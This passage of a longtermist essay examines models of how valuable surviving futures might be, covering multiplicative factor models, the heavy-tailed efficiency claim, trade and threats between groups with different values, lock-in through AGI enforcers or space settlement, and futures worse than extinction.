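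The full distribution takes one more step. If a score x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that −ln x is greater than t is e^(−t), so −ln x follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Adding up N of these gives s = −ln v, which follows a gamma distribution with density s^(N−1) e^(−s)/(N−1)!. Converting back from s to v divides the density by v, which cancels the e^(−s). The probability density of v is therefore:

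(−ln v)^(N−1) / (N−1)!

The density is flat with one factor, but with more factors it is highest near zero and falls all the way to v = 1. In the table, a value of 1 means a perfect score on every factor.

| Number of factors | Mean | Median | 99.99th percentile | Chance of reaching half the 99.99th-percentile value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 16% |
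| 3 | 0.125 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.11 | 0.08% |

The average score on each factor is 0.5 in every row, so the futures get worse only because more factors have to go right. With five factors, even a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034. Futures do not cluster at high values, and the best tenth, worth more than about 0.09 each, account for a little over half of the expected value.

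### Where the top of the scale goes

Forethought's *Better Futures* series, which includes the essay, gives the best feasible future in the five-factor model a value of 0.48. That is the value at the 99.9th percentile, but the essay defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, where the value is about 0.64.

This looks like a slip, but it noticeably changes the scale. If 0.48 counts as 1, the average surviving future scores 0.065 and 1.6% of futures are mostly great. If 0.64 counts as 1, the average falls to 0.049 and 0.6% are mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough threshold for a fussy theory is 1%, so the choice of percentile determines which side of it the model falls on.

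Both figures may also be too low. The best feasible future is a percentile of all futures, including those in which people aim for the best, but the toy model describes only futures in which they don't. If there were even a one-in-a-thousand chance that people would aim at all five factors and get them almost exactly right, the best feasible future would be worth nearly 1. Only about 0.08% of the futures in the toy model would then be mostly great.

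### If the factors move together, or add up

The factors are unlikely to be independent. A civilisation that reasons carefully about population ethics will probably reason carefully about digital beings too, and a fanatical one could get everything wrong at once. At the extreme, every factor has the same score x, and the value of a future with five factors is x^5. The mean is then 1/6, more than five times the mean under independence, and the chance of a mostly-great future rises from 0.6% to 13%. The average score on each factor is unchanged, but high scores now occur in the same futures, so they are no longer multiplied by low ones.

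Averaging the five scores instead of multiplying them makes an even bigger difference. The mean is 0.5, the 99.99th percentile is about 0.92, and about 62% of futures are mostly great. The target in this model is therefore narrow almost entirely because the scores are multiplied.

Multiplying is plainly right for some theories. Total utilitarians value a population at its size times its average wellbeing, so a vast civilisation of beings with almost no wellbeing is worth very little. For goods such as autonomy and diversity, Moorhouse and MacAskill rely more on judgement. They think a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, as could one of diverse but engineered drones. Someone might reply that diversity would improve a future of happy, free people, but that its absence doesn't ruin everything else.

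They also draw an analogy with individual lives. Someone with good relationships and plenty of money but severe depression may have wellbeing much closer to the median than to the best lives. This supports some interaction between the factors, but an otherwise good life with one serious problem is rarely worth almost nothing. Suppose that abundance guaranteed a score of at least 0.5 on each of the five factors, with every score from 0.5 to 1 equally likely. The mean product would be 0.24, and about 8% of futures would be mostly great, which is still unusual but far less rare than in the original model.

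### Whether fragile futures are worth working on

The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the comments on MacAskill and finm's summary. If value depends on many fragile factors, many will still go wrong whichever ones people fix. Multiplying the value of such a future by ten might be easier, but going from 10^−10 of the optimum to 10^−9 adds very little value. In a world where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right systematically, a success would secure the optimum. Shulman therefore saw more to gain from protecting worlds like that against disruption, for example by a permanent dictator with whimsical aims.

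MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors: he thought Shulman was right if there are 100, but perhaps not if there are five. In the toy model, raising one factor from an average score to a perfect one doubles the mean, which adds 0.031 with five factors, 0.001 with ten, and about 10^−30 with 100. In a world that would otherwise reach the optimum, lowering the chance of a disaster by one percentage point adds 0.01. If both projects were equally difficult, perfecting a factor would be about three times as valuable as lowering the risk in the five-factor model, and about a tenth as valuable in the ten-factor model.

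MacAskill also pointed out that one could make a difference in worlds where society has already got every factor but one right. Perfecting the last factor would add 0.5 to their value on average. Or one could try to improve all the factors together, which Moorhouse suggested might amount to preventing the disruption Shulman had in mind.

These replies give people a reason to work on fragile futures, but they don't change where most of the expected value is. Someone who is evenly split between the five-factor model and a world where every surviving civilisation reaches the optimum should think 97% of the expected value lies in the second world. This calculation assumes that the optimum is equally valuable in both, which is reasonable if the worlds differ only in how people behave. MacAskill's objection was that they might differ in which moral theory is true, and then a score of 1 might not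 represent the same amount of value in each.

### Value per unit of resources

A civilisation might also miss most of the possible value by producing far less moral value per unit of resources than it could. If the value of each region of space and time adds to the total, some arrangement of matter and energy must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future would contain as many copies of it as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill say this arrangement might be as large as a planet, or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer running a brief experience of bliss. If few of the likely uses of resources are even half as efficient, a civilisation could fill the reachable universe with pleasant things and still achieve less than half of the possible value.

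Moorhouse and MacAskill think efficiency probably has a heavy-tailed distribution. Wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes all do. But those are measures of size, popularity or usefulness, and it's unclear how much we can infer from them about what is valuable in itself.

MacAskill and Assadi examine a more extreme claim, because they want to know whether differences in efficiency could support the two-cluster view. They call it Extremity of the Best. It starts from D, the distribution over how efficiently people will use resources in the future, given the evidence available now and assuming no near-term extinction. It then compares two averages:

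- the average efficiency of ordinary good uses, meaning those with positive value that are less than 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile of D;
- the average efficiency of near-optimal uses, meaning those at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in D.

Extremity of the Best is true if the average value of near-optimal uses is more than 1,000 times that of ordinary good ones. Both averages exclude harmful uses and those that fall between the two cut-offs.

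A heavy tail alone doesn't guarantee such a large ratio. Suppose efficiency is lognormal and physical limits cut it off at the 99.99th percentile. If one standard deviation multiplies efficiency by 2.7, near-optimal uses are about 24 times as efficient as ordinary good ones. The ratio rises to about 260 if the multiplier is 7.4, and to about 1,400 if it is 20. All three distributions are heavy-tailed, but only the last meets the condition, so defending Extremity of the Best requires specifying how heavy the tail is.

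### Constraints on the shape

Lognormal and Pareto distributions are the usual choices for heavy-tailed quantities, but neither can describe efficiency as a whole because both allow only positive values. Efficiency can be negative, since people can use resources to create suffering.

It is more sensible to give harmful uses their own tail than to shift the whole curve to the left, though a separate tail requires separate evidence. The size of a shift would determine how bad the worst use could be, and evidence about good uses doesn't settle that. Negative values also make the overall average a poor standard of comparison. If the harm nearly cancelled the good, the average would be close to zero, and the best use could be thousands of times better than average without being much better than an ordinary good one. MacAskill and Assadi avoid this problem by leaving harmful uses out.

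The distribution probably also has an upper limit. If value depends on conscious experience, and experience depends on computation, then limits on the computation a unit of resources can support also limit the value it can produce. More generally, current physics seems to allow only a finite, though enormous, number of ways to arrange the matter and energy in the accessible universe. This would rule out an infinite tail, but the limit could still be far above anything people have experienced.

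MacAskill and Assadi expect some extra probability at the very top of the distribution, because some future people will try to do as much good as possible. They expect less extra probability at the very bottom, because a few may try to do as much harm as possible.

They also reject one argument for Extremity of the Best, that almost all likely uses of resources will be worthless compared with the best because almost all *possible* arrangements of matter have no value. Something rare among all the possibilities, such as an aeroplane, can still be likely if people set out to make it. The uses people choose will come from a minuscule and unrepresentative part of the space of possibilities. The essay in Forethought's 2025 series is open to this criticism, because a footnote supports its claim that few uses come close to the best by observing that the vast majority of possible uses have essentially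 no value.

A very heavy tail would also be a problem for the scale, because a near-best future could then be far worse than some of the futures above it. OscarD, another commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, asked whether much of the value might lie in the best 0.01% of futures, beyond the point that counts as 1. In the five-factor model, those futures account for only about 0.2% of the expected value. But if the value of futures followed a Pareto distribution in which the top 20% held 80% of the value, the best 0.01% would hold about 28%.

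### Evidence from intense experiences

Most of the direct evidence about Extremity of the Best concerns human pleasure and pain, so it is most relevant if hedonism is true. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men exaggerated.

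Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to measure such differences, asking whether the most intense experiences are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they paid people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $1.75 each to describe their most pleasurable and most painful experiences, rate the top ones from 0 to 10, and estimate how many times more intense the most extreme one was than the second most extreme.

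Of the survey's 110 responses, 97 remained after likely bots and people who hadn't taken it seriously were removed. These included 77 usable answers about pleasure and 77 about pain. For both, the median respondent rated their most intense experience as twice as intense as the next. More than 85% gave a larger ratio than their own scores out of 10 implied. Simulated answers matched the survey better when experiences followed a lognormal distribution than when they followed a normal one.

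Taken literally, the answers suggest a very heavy tail. If intensity follows a Pareto distribution, the chance that it exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α). The chance that someone's most intense experience is more than r times as intense as her second most intense is r^(−α), however many experiences she has had. A median ratio of 2 implies α = 1. A quarter of people should then report a ratio above 4, and the actual upper quartiles were 3.5 for pleasure and 5 for pain. A Pareto distribution with α = 1 and no upper limit has no finite average.

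But the answers probably shouldn't be taken so literally. Intensity has no agreed unit, and someone who remembers that one experience was much stronger than another may say "twice" because it is a convenient number. In the cleaned samples, 12 people rated their second most painful experience above their most painful one, and 13 made the same mistake about pleasure. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also excluded ratios of 100 or more, in case respondents meant them figuratively. This was cautious, since those answers would have favoured their hypothesis, but it also shows how much the results depend on how a few numbers are interpreted. The study was a small pilot that relied on people's memories of unusual events.

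Research on perception suggests a lighter tail. According to Weber-Fechner laws, the felt intensity of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its physical intensity, so each tenfold increase in a light's brightness adds the same amount to the sensation. Perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows this pattern, and MacAskill and Assadi cite some evidence that pleasant feelings do too. If so, spending more resources on the same pleasure soon becomes inefficient. There could still be huge differences between *kinds* of experience. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, while either is many times better than eating ice cream.

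People's choices between gambles provide some evidence against Extremity of the Best. In straw polls, MacAskill and Assadi found that people generally wouldn't accept a 50% chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, though they may simply not want to die. A cleaner test is to ask someone to choose between ten years that are continuously as good as the best moments of her life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years that are neutral overall. If she prefers the guarantee, she values the best possible experience at less than 1,000 times the best she has had. In another version, the gamble is replaced with three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral years. Three days is about one part in 1,200 of ten years, so preferring the ten good years implies a similar limit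 of about 1,200 times.

MacAskill and Assadi think the guarantee is better, or at least not clearly worse. This is weaker evidence against their claim than it seems, because the test compares the best possible experience with the best moments of a human life, while Extremity of the Best compares near-optimal uses with ordinary good ones. If the best possible experience is 100 times as good as someone's best moments, and those moments are 20 times as good as a typical good experience, the relevant ratio is 2,000.

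Human preferences may also be a poor guide to what other minds could experience. A person can die within minutes and lose every chance to reproduce, but nothing she could gain in that time would help her reproduce by as much. That may be why evolution made terrible pain much easier to cause than rapturous joy. Beings with a different history, or beings designed for joy, might not share this limit.

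The most important gap in all this evidence is that it doesn't show how many resources more intense experiences require. A mind that feels a thousand times as much joy as a human but uses a thousand times as much energy produces no more joy per unit of energy than a human does. To support Extremity of the Best, intensity would have to rise much faster than the resources needed to produce it.

Other theories of wellbeing make the question harder. If wellbeing consists in satisfying preferences, the answer depends on whether a being that wants something more strongly benefits more from getting it. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, MacAskill and Assadi see no obvious way to tell whether the most profound response to the most beautiful possible thing would be worth more than appreciating a thousand ordinary sunsets.

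### How much the narrow-target view needs

MacAskill's published positions on efficiency differ in emphasis. In the 2025 essay, he and Moorhouse thought a heavy-tailed distribution was likely and considered this part of their argument "fairly robust". In the 2026 paper, he and Assadi recommend agnosticism about Extremity of the Best.

One reason for the confidence in 2025 was an argument from uncertainty. If someone isn't sure whether efficiency has a heavy tail, her overall distribution will have one, because the heavy-tailed possibility dominates the extremes. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the best use is 10 times as good as an ordinary one, and a 10% chance that it is 10,000 times as good. If she holds the value of the ordinary use fixed, the best use is on average 1,009 times as good, just enough for Extremity of the Best. If she instead holds the value of the best use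 fixed, that value is only about 11 times the average value of the ordinary use.

So the argument depends on which value she holds fixed. MacAskill and Assadi point out that she should also give some credence to a ratio of 100,000, and to one of ten billion. If she holds fixed the value that favours Extremity of the Best, the most extreme possibilities will dominate her estimate unless her credence falls as fast as the ratios rise.

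The two positions are compatible, however, because the narrow-target view requires only that few of the futures people would reach without aiming for the best feasible one are worth at least half as much as it. That can be true even if the ratio is far below 1,000. If efficiency is a product of five factors, as in the toy model, near-optimal uses are only about 30 times as efficient as ordinary good ones, yet just 0.6% of futures are mostly great. The ratio reaches 1,000 with about ten factors. Someone could therefore reject Extremity of the Best and still think that most surviving futures will fall far short, but they would find it much harder to argue that anything less than a near-ideal future is worth almost nothing.

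## The view that value is spread across the whole range

MacAskill and Assadi give two general arguments against the two-cluster view, on which a future worth about 0.5 almost never happens. First, even if only the very best use of resources had any value, a civilisation could put half its resources to that use and waste the rest, which would make its future worth about 0.5. Second, someone who is unsure which distribution is right should average the candidates, and the average can have plenty of probability in the middle even if one of the candidates has none there. MacAskill and Assadi claim only that the future isn't all or nothing, not that every value is equally likely.

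### Dividing the resources

Groups with different moral views may one day divide space into territories, roughly in proportion to the power each has when settlement begins. On the linear view, value is proportional to the resources used well. If one group uses its territory in the best possible way and the others produce nothing of value, the future's value equals that group's share of the territory. The total can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible future, even though each star system has either its full value or none.

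If a forecaster thinks every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that the future is worth less than v is v. Her distribution is flat, with 10% of the probability below 0.1, 80% between 0.1 and 0.9, and 10% above 0.9. Its expected value is 0.5. A winner-takes-all war that the first group has a 50% chance of winning has the same expected value, but none of the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

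Whether the groups divide space or fight affects which work counts as reducing existential risk. If they divide space, winning people over to the first group's views might raise its share from 50% to 51%, which adds 0.01 to the value of a surviving future. MacAskill and Assadi don't count this as reducing existential risk, because the change to humanity's potential isn't drastic. If the groups fight, the same persuasion might raise the first group's chance of victory from 50% to 51%. That also adds 0.01, but defeat would be an existential catastrophe, so someone following Maxipok would favour the work. The two-cluster view is therefore more plausible for someone who expects a single group to end up with everything.

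A flat distribution is only an illustration, and people with the best aims may well be a small minority. Suppose their share is between one millionth and one, with each factor of ten equally likely. About 83% of the probability lies below 0.1, 16% between 0.1 and 0.9, and less than 1% above 0.9. The expected value is 0.07, and four-fifths of it comes from futures between 0.1 and 0.9, as in the earlier log-uniform example.

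The number of groups also affects the distribution. Suppose 10,000 groups hold equal territories, and each has an independent 50% chance of using its territory well. Successes and failures nearly balance, so the total value will almost certainly be between 0.48 and 0.52. If there is also some chance of extinction, the distribution again has two clusters, one at 0 and one near 0.5. But the upper cluster is fixed only if nobody can change the 50% chance. A reform that raised every group's chance to 51% would move the whole cluster, so the two clusters alone don't justify Maxipok.

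The groups probably wouldn't be independent either, since they would share a history and perhaps the same advisers. If the forecaster thinks their common chance of success is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, her distribution is flat again, no matter how many groups there are.

Individuals can also divide their wealth, spending perhaps a third on themselves, a third on what is really good and a third on a mistaken cause. A world of such people would end up in the middle of the range even without territorial division. The same reasoning limits how far convergence supports the two-cluster view. If good societies drift towards the ideal but some groups never become good, the future is worth roughly the share of resources that the good societies control.

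### What a minority can buy

So far, each group has used only what it was given. If groups can trade, a minority might get much more than its initial share of what it cares about. Forethought compares this to a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he could buy most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have his money.

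People can also trade for moral reasons. Someone who cares a lot about recycling might agree to stop littering if a neighbour who hates litter agrees to recycle, and both would think the world had improved. On a cosmic scale, suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get almost everything it wanted. The Milky Way has a few hundred billion stars, out of roughly 10^22 star systems that humanity could reach, so the utilitarians would give up less than one part in ten billion.

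This deal works because the two groups want different things. Groups might also differ in how much they value nearby resources, how patient they are, or how willing they are to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make such deals easier because it could enforce contracts and search for bargains with very little effort.

Trade is much less promising between two groups that both value resources linearly. Each additional galaxy is worth as much to them as the last, so one group's gain tends to be the other's loss. The main exception is a "hybrid good", a use of resources that both groups value highly. For example, hedonists and people who prize wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

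A simple model shows how good the hybrid would have to be. Suppose a minority controls a share s of all resources, and each unit devoted to the hybrid is worth h to either group, where a unit of its own ideal is worth 1. Without trade, the minority gets s and the majority gets 1 − s. If they devote a share c of everything to the hybrid and the rest to the majority's ideal, the majority gets 1 − c(1 − h). It will agree only if this is at least 1 − s, so c can be at most s/(1 − h). The minority then gets hc, which is at most:

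s × h/(1 − h)

This applies if h is above 0.5 and the result doesn't require c to exceed 1. With h = 0.9, a minority with 1% of the resources can achieve up to 9% of what it wants, and one with 10% can achieve up to 90%. With h = 0.6, the same minorities can achieve at most 1.5% and 15%. Forethought thinks good hybrids are unlikely if each group's ideal is very specific. Similar views may even be harder to reconcile than different ones, since two people who each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have little to offer each other.

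If the correct moral view is linear, a lot therefore depends on how much its supporters control before bargaining with other linear groups. Today, people who care about what happens on a cosmic scale are unusually likely to be altruists, but in a much richer society, many selfish people might also want ever more galaxies. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1 person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences. With one altruist per 100 people, that is a tenth. Easily satisfied people would trade away distant galaxies for little in return, so the linear groups might end up with nearly everything and the altruists with about a tenth of it. Even a tenth is optimistic for any particular moral view, because altruists disagree with one another.

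Whether trade spreads futures across the range depends on which view of value is correct. If the correct view is easily satisfied, even a small minority that holds it can trade for almost everything that matters, and most surviving futures end up near 1, in the upper cluster that Maxipok depends on. If the correct view is linear, trade is more likely to leave the future somewhere in the middle.

### When trade goes wrong

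Bargaining also makes threats possible. Suppose Bob cares about cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless he gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world is worse according to his values than if she had never existed. If he gives in, she may use the resources for something worthless. People with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

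A small number of threats could do a lot of damage. Suppose 60% of resources go to the best use, which alone would make the future worth 0.6, but 5% go to carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats does ten times as much harm as a well-used unit does good, the future is worth only 0.1, and if 6% went to threats it would be no better than extinction.

Forethought judges how likely trade is to produce a mostly-great future on different views of value. On a bounded view, the value of good things has an upper limit. Its answer then depends on whether bad things are subtracted before the limit applies or counted separately, in which case extra good can't offset them.

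| View of value | Mostly-great future if people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with bads subtracted first and not weighing much more than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, with bads subtracted first but weighing much more than goods | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, with bads counted separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worth nothing or less | Likely |
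| Unbounded, with bads not weighing much more than goods | Uncertain, and unlikely without good hybrids | Doubtful |
| Unbounded, with bads weighing much more than goods | Unlikely | Doubtful |

Preventing threats therefore matters on most of these views, though Forethought isn't sure that a legal system that reliably prevented them would be stable or acceptable to everyone. It also says it hasn't studied threats in depth. There is little public writing about them, partly because researchers worry that spreading the idea could make threats more common.

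Trade can also fail because too few people have power. Suppose one person in 1,000 would come to hold the correct view. A million people chosen at random would almost certainly include about 1,000 of them, but a ruling group of ten would have only about a 1% chance of including one. If nobody in power bargains for the best outcome, it could easily never happen.

Even if many people have a say, a majority could ban things that only a minority values. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay on convergence and trade, compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs. A hedonist might say those laws ban some of the best goods people could buy.

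The timing of an agreement also matters. People who aren't yet rich might settle for a comfortable life and let others have the distant galaxies. Once they have a comfortable life, they may want galaxies too, and the same bargaining procedure would divide space quite differently.

People with the correct view might also get their way by force. Forethought sets this possibility aside because it sees no reason to think they would be more likely to win than anyone else. That is a reason not to count on force, but on a linear view it doesn't make force worse than a peaceful split. If a group's chance of winning equals its share of power, and fighting destroys nothing, the expected value is the same either way. Force does change the shape of the distribution, because it replaces a middling future with a gamble between the extremes.

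MacAskill still considers trade between people with different values the most likely way to get close to a near-best future. Leaving aside the risk of astronomical suffering, which he calls "a big caveat", he thinks the prospect of such trade is enough to put the expected value of the future comfortably above 1%. He doesn't give separate probabilities for successful trade or for threats. His best guess of 5–10% for the expected value of the future if we survive is compatible with very different distributions. An expected value of 7% could mean a 7% chance of an ideal future, or a guarantee that people with the right aims will control 7% of the resources.

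### Averaging rival distributions

Someone who finds the argument from division plausible, but isn't sure of it, might think that futures will probably fall into two clusters while giving some credence to a more even spread. Her overall distribution should then be the average of the two distributions, weighted by her credence in each.

Suppose the two-cluster distribution puts 50% of the probability at 0 and 50% at 1, and the rival distribution is flat.

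| Credence in the two-cluster distribution | Below 0.1 | Between 0.1 and 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 46% | 8% | 46% |
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% |

If she gives the two-cluster view even odds, 40% of the probability lies in the middle, so the average is clearly not the two-cluster distribution she started with. If she is 90% confident in it, the middle holds only 8%, and whether the average still has two clusters depends more on whether 8% counts as "little" probability between them. The argument is most effective against people who find the two-cluster view attractive but are far from certain of it.

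Someone unsure which distribution is right can work out what a project achieves under each. Suppose better institutions would add 0.02 to the value of the future if the flat distribution is right and nothing if the two-cluster one is. At even odds, they add 0.01 on average, half of what they would add if the flat distribution were certain.

Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, suggests that this uncertainty may be the deepest problem for the two-cluster view. In the full paper, however, MacAskill and Assadi call the simple version of the argument "too quick", because the clusters can remain after averaging if much more is at stake when the two-cluster view is true.

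Suppose the best future would be worth 1,000 units if the two-cluster view is true, but only one unit if the flat distribution is. If the two views are equally likely, there is a 25% chance of 1,000 units and a 25% chance of nothing. The other 50% is spread between nothing and one unit. On a scale where 1,000 units count as 1, that 50% lies between 0 and 0.001. The average therefore has two clusters again, with 75% of its probability near 0 and 25% at 1.

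This problem arises only if the value of the best outcome differs between the two distributions. If the forecaster is sure of her moral theory and unsure only whether future groups will divide space or fight over it, the best outcome is worth the same either way, and she can average the two distributions. If she is unsure which moral theory is true, she needs a way to compare how much is at stake under each, and philosophers disagree about how to do that or whether it is possible.

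MacAskill and Assadi doubt that the caveat rescues the two-cluster view. Objective moral truths might be necessary for people to converge on the best future, and might also raise the stakes, but people could still ignore those truths or avoid learning them. MacAskill and Assadi also see no reason why the best futures should be better if value has an upper limit than if it doesn't. The caveat has more force if the best uses of resources are vastly more efficient than ordinary ones, because some ways of comparing moral theories then make the best futures worth more. But those methods again let the most extreme theories dominate, and the expected value may then have no finite limit.

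### Why a middling future might stay that way

A future in which good and bad groups each hold half of space is worth 0.5 only if the division lasts. If either side eventually took over, such futures would not stay in the middle of the range. MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways a division of power could become permanent.

One way institutions could last indefinitely is through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a human can. The researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that such a system could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Human institutions drift partly because the people who run them die and their successors have different ideas. A digital enforcer could store exact copies of itself in many places and reload the original to check that its goals hadn't changed. Humans could design the rules, or AI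 systems could set up stable institutions of their own. Either way, the enforcer might block any attempt to change the rules.

The other is through the settlement of space. A group that holds a star system may be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. The attacker would have to hit specific targets from light-years away, and the defenders could put up clouds of protective dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to capture. If so, the first settlers could keep their territory, and their values with it, for as long as they liked. Forethought notes that territory could still change hands through trade.

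Events before AGI or space settlement can matter because they affect who is in charge when those technologies arrive. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator whose hold on power is secure for only ten years. He uses that time to develop ways of holding on for another 20, and reaches AGI before those 20 years are up. AGI then lets him keep power permanently, when his rule would normally have been brief.

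MacAskill and Assadi also use these mechanisms to answer the objection that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade. Even if that were true, it would support only the narrower rule of keeping civilisation going in some form, which would change people's priorities. An AI takeover that killed every human could still leave a civilisation of AI systems that began on Earth, so preventing a takeover would no longer count as preserving civilisation. Anyone who stops working on trajectory changes because they fade would therefore also lose preserving civilisation as a reason to work on AI safety, which Ord has ranked as the most important way to reduce existential risk.

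MacAskill and Assadi don't calculate a probability of lock-in from the two mechanisms, and permanence is a demanding standard. A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each century has only even odds of lasting about 6,900 years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, its chance of collapse would have to be below about one in 14,000 per century. An AI enforcer with many backups might keep the risk that low, but no human institution has existed long enough for us to know whether it could.

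Still, the objection has to show that permanence is extremely unlikely, not just doubtful. Suppose a reform would raise the value of a surviving future by 20% if it lasted, but has only a 5% chance of lasting. The reform raises expected value by 1%, as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.8%. Preventing extinction faces a similar problem, because saving civilisation this century adds little to the far future if civilisation is likely to die out in the next few thousand years anyway.

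If lock-in is a real possibility, people can try to delay it as well as influence it. MacAskill and Assadi suggest treaties that expire unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. These measures could be valuable even to someone who has no idea which final division would be best.

### A weaker two-cluster claim

A defender of Maxipok could grant that some lasting outcomes fall in the middle of the range but deny that many do. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotton-Barratt objects that MacAskill and Assadi chose an especially strong version of Maxipok. He argues that this version depends on an equally strong version of the two-cluster view, which he finds implausible and doubts that Bostrom held. He thinks people should judge a rule of thumb by how often it gives good answers compared with the alternatives.

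In his own version, he suggests that most of the things that would predictably and permanently move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have had. Each of these would be an existential catastrophe in its own right. He has "much more intuitive sympathy" for this claim than for the stronger one, but he doesn't argue for it in detail. He also accepts exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

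If he is right, Maxipok remains a decent guide to harmful lock-ins, and a permanent 5% loss like the one in the world-government example would be unusual. Suppose ten lock-ins are equally likely, and nine would leave only 5% of the value while the tenth would leave half. Someone who ignored the tenth would still be paying attention to about 94% of the expected loss.

But the claim doesn't show that preventing a severe lock-in is always better. In the same example, preventing a severe lock-in saves 0.95 of the value and preventing the milder one saves 0.5. Someone whose money could reduce the probability of the milder one by more than about twice as much should spend it there. Cotton-Barratt's complaint that MacAskill and Assadi haven't shown how to find projects that beat Maxipok is fair, but his claim doesn't show that such projects are rare.

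It also leaves open how good the future would be without a harmful lock-in. If that future could be worth anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on who settles space and what they agree to, the distribution has no upper cluster. Someone could accept his claim and still think it worthwhile to help the people with the best aims get a larger share.

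## The view that futures worse than extinction must be counted

Most of the distributions in the previous sections have no values below zero, the value of extinction. Such a distribution can't have a negative average, so anyone who uses one has assumed that survival is better than extinction in expectation. Some longtermists doubt this because the future could contain suffering on an astronomical scale, a possibility they call a suffering risk, or s-risk.

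Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to extinction, 60% to a future worth 0.1, and 9% to a best feasible future, worth 1. She gives the remaining 1% to a terrible future worth −x. Her expected value is:

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 1 − 0.01x = 0.15 − 0.01x

This is negative if x is more than 15. She would still be 99% confident that the future will be no worse than extinction, and her median would still be 0.1.

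On this scale, a future has a value of −15 if a gamble with a 1-in-16 chance of it and a 15-in-16 chance of the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction. Someone who thinks extinction would be better than that gamble should give the terrible future a value below −15. That is not a strange judgement if the terrible future has as many tortured beings as the best one has happy ones.

If x is 20, her expected value is −0.05, so saving civilisation from extinction does harm on average. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival, with the mix of surviving futures unchanged, lowers expected value by about 0.0007. But halving the chance of the terrible future, even if extinction replaces it, adds 0.1 and makes the expected value positive again. Her conclusions depend mostly on x and the 1% chance of the terrible future, the two numbers she has least evidence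 about.

### Three distributions and three priorities

Some invented numbers show why the three distributions in the forum post *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* lead to different priorities. (The post's graphs have a roughly logarithmic axis, so that values of either sign and very different sizes fit on it.)

One version of this view puts significant probability on very bad futures. If extinction is worth 0, the best feasible future 1, and a terrible future −10, then moving one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to extinction adds 0.1 to expected value. That is ten times as much as moving one percentage point from extinction to the best feasible future. On this version, the priority is to prevent terrible futures or make them less bad.

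In another distribution, terrible futures are very unlikely but good ones vary enormously in value. Say a moderately good future is worth 0.001 and an astronomically good one is worth 1. Moving a percentage point of probability from extinction to the moderately good future adds 0.00001, while moving one from the moderately good future to the astronomically good one adds about 0.01, roughly a thousand times as much. Someone who accepts this distribution should try to make good futures better, as people who hold the narrow-target view usually recommend.

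In the last case, near-term extinction and a moderately good future are both likely, and both extremes are almost impossible. Preventing extinction is the top priority. This case is a version of the two-cluster view, in which a moderately good future scores close to 1 because nothing much better is feasible.

These distributions show how much there is to gain from each kind of work, but not how hard it would be to gain it. One reader of the post objects that a high risk of extinction isn't by itself a reason to work on preventing it, because the same risk also lowers the value of the future. The case for that work depends on how far people can reduce the risk. The same goes for terrible futures, so someone who has no idea how to make them less likely might reasonably work on something else.

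The three camps disagree partly about ethics. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, will concentrate on the worst futures. But people with the same ethics can disagree about which futures are likely, and most of the dispute about whether the average value is positive is about that.

### Whether people will aim at good more than harm

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the best-known case for a positive average in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They assume that value is the sum of the welfare of all sentient beings. They ask whether settling space would be good on average, because nearly all the beings who might ever live would live in futures where civilisation settles space.

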